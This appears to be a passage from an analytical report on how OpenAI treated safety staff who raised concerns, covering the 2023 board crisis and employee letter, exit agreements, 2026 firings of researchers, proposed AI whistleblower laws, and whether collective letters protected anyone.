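Sayidali and colleagues consider the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, the strongest federal proposal. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face hack and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would protect her. The bill would also stop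 companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in late August, according to Sayidali and colleagues. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

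### Did the 2023 letter push safety staff aside?

The best evidence that the November 2023 board crisis hurt OpenAI staff who raised safety concerns comes from people who left. Kokotajlo told Fortune that three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and that this more or less settled the question for him. Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI fired him, a lawyer asked what he had done during the crisis. Sutskever signed the employee letter calling for Altman's return, but he still lost his board seat and left six months later.

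These accounts are about the crisis as a whole, and it is hard to separate the letter's effect from the rest. Investors and executives were also pressing the board to bring Altman back, and the directors might have given in to them even without the letter. In that case, safety staff would have lost the same allies anyway. The letter is much more to blame for that loss if the directors gave in because of the threat of mass resignation.

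Some of the tension at OpenAI also predated the crisis. Kokotajlo was already concerned about the company's culture, and several senior safety researchers had left to found Anthropic in 2021. Leike publicly called for the board to resign in 2023, so it is hard to argue that he lost his place for backing it. His complaints in 2024 were about computing power and the priority given to products.

Commercial growth could account for much of this. Senior staff left as OpenAI moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy, which cited a Financial Times report based on interviews with ten current and former employees. Those who left included Jerry Tworek, who had led work on the o1 reasoning model and said he wanted to try research that was hard to do at OpenAI. If the company was neglecting long-term research of every kind, safety researchers would probably have lost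 resources even if nobody had written a letter in 2023.

Outside offers also drew people away. Leike, Schulman and Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, all joined Anthropic, where their skills were in demand. Ngo (2025) reported in *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* that Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers. Meta's hiring came too late to explain the 2024 departures, but it is a reminder that people with no safety grievance left too. Joining Anthropic doesn't rule out a grievance, since someone unhappy at OpenAI would have been more willing to listen to a recruiter.

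The three researchers fired in 2026 wrote that until the week of their firing, people at OpenAI could disagree openly and managers encouraged them to consult outside experts. Their account is evidence against the idea that safety staff never recovered from 2023. Wang had returned to the company in 2025 after leading a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The three researchers were trying to win over former colleagues and may have made the old culture sound better than it was, but people who have just been fired don't usually praise their employer's past behavior.

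A better test would compare safety staff who signed the 2023 letter with those who didn't. Suppose 30% of the signers had left by the end of 2024, compared with 70% of the others. That would be consistent with managers excluding people who hadn't signed, but those people may already have been unhappier with the company. Researchers would need to know how each person felt before the crisis and whether managers changed that person's duties, budget or access afterwards.

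The crisis probably weakened safety staff because they lost allies on the board. Apart from Aschenbrenner's account, there is much less evidence that colleagues or managers held it against anyone who had not signed the employee letter.

### Did later punishments silence others?

In 2024, Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on research about the risks of AGI, which he blamed on the communications and lobbying teams' growing influence over what staff could publish. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, also listed limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving that October. Such limits can make it hard for staff to publish even if the company never fires anyone, so these accounts aren't clear evidence that the April dismissals had frightened people.

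The exit agreements are stronger evidence that a penalty kept people quiet. Former employees had millions of dollars at stake, and several began speaking openly only after OpenAI released them from the ban. The four current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" anonymously presumably also feared punishment.

The three researchers made the most direct claim in 2026, writing that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". They had probably heard this from friends still at the company, but they didn't say how many. No current employee seems to have confirmed it under their own name, though that would be expected whether or not the claim was true.

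They gave a plausible reason why these firings might frighten people more than most firings do. Suppose a safety researcher regularly sends drafts to outside experts, joins calls with them and shares test results. If OpenAI had said it fired Korbak for sending a particular file, she could avoid doing that and continue the rest. Since she doesn't know why OpenAI fired him, she may stop all of it. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing anything about the three by publishing clear rules on what staff may share.

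Other firings may have had a similar effect, even if the stated reason was unrelated to safety. In early 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company said she had sexually discriminated against a male coworker, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". Her colleagues can't easily tell who is right. A story like this can make people cautious whether or not the employer retaliated, as Morrison and Milliken argued about missed promotions.

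Many people still spoke publicly. In the same week as the news about the executive, one OpenAI researcher announced in The New York Times that she had quit over the company's advertising plans, and an engineer posted that he felt AI was an existential threat. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though they had the company's approval. These examples show that the earlier punishments didn't silence everyone, but not how many more people would have spoken if OpenAI had never fired anyone.

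To test whether fear kept OpenAI's staff from meeting with outside safety groups, researchers could count those meetings before and after October 1, 2026, and compare the change with that at another company. If, for example, meetings fell from 100 a month to 60 at OpenAI and from 100 to 90 at Anthropic, something specific to OpenAI might account for a drop of about 30. Some of that drop might still come from new rules on sharing information rather than fear.

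The threat of losing equity probably kept some former staff quiet until May 2024. It is unclear whether the firings silenced current staff, and little time has passed since the October 2026 firings.

### Did collective letters protect anyone?

The 2023 letter got Altman his job back. It also protected the people who signed it, because no manager could have punished more than 700 people for demanding what most of the managers also wanted. Safety staff who disagreed with management never had that kind of support.

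OpenAI withdrew the exit agreements because Kokotajlo refused to sign, Vox published articles about them, and other former employees were willing to show documents to a reporter. "A Right to Warn" came out after the withdrawal, but it may have helped to prevent the company from quietly bringing the terms back. OpenAI didn't publicly accept all four of the letter's principles, and the three employees' complaints show that the rules on talking to outsiders were still in dispute in 2026.

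The letter may have had more effect through politics. Sayidali and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI employees need better legal protection, and California's SB 53 partly enacts two of the letter's ideas by requiring large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel and barring retaliation for certain reports about risk. But legislators had other reasons to act, including the exit agreements themselves.

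Former employees risk less than current staff when they act together. In 2025 a group of them signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to free its business from nonprofit control. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that Anthropic had a similar corporate structure and that some of the former employees now worked there. The organizers answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed worked at Anthropic. Safety researchers who leave for a rival can more easily give up an OpenAI salary, but the move also lets OpenAI question their motives.

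Soon after that letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The company said it decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The former employees probably helped, but officials with the power to block the plan surely mattered more.

Collective letters have rarely gotten dismissed researchers their jobs back. Thousands of people signed a letter supporting Timnit Gebru, but she did not return to Google. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* with hundreds of colleagues would not have protected Korbak, Balesni or Wang, because those colleagues had promised only to support a policy. For a letter to protect its signers, they would have to agree in advance on what to do if the company fires one of them, such as demanding an independent review or refusing to take over that person's work. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have made such an agreement.
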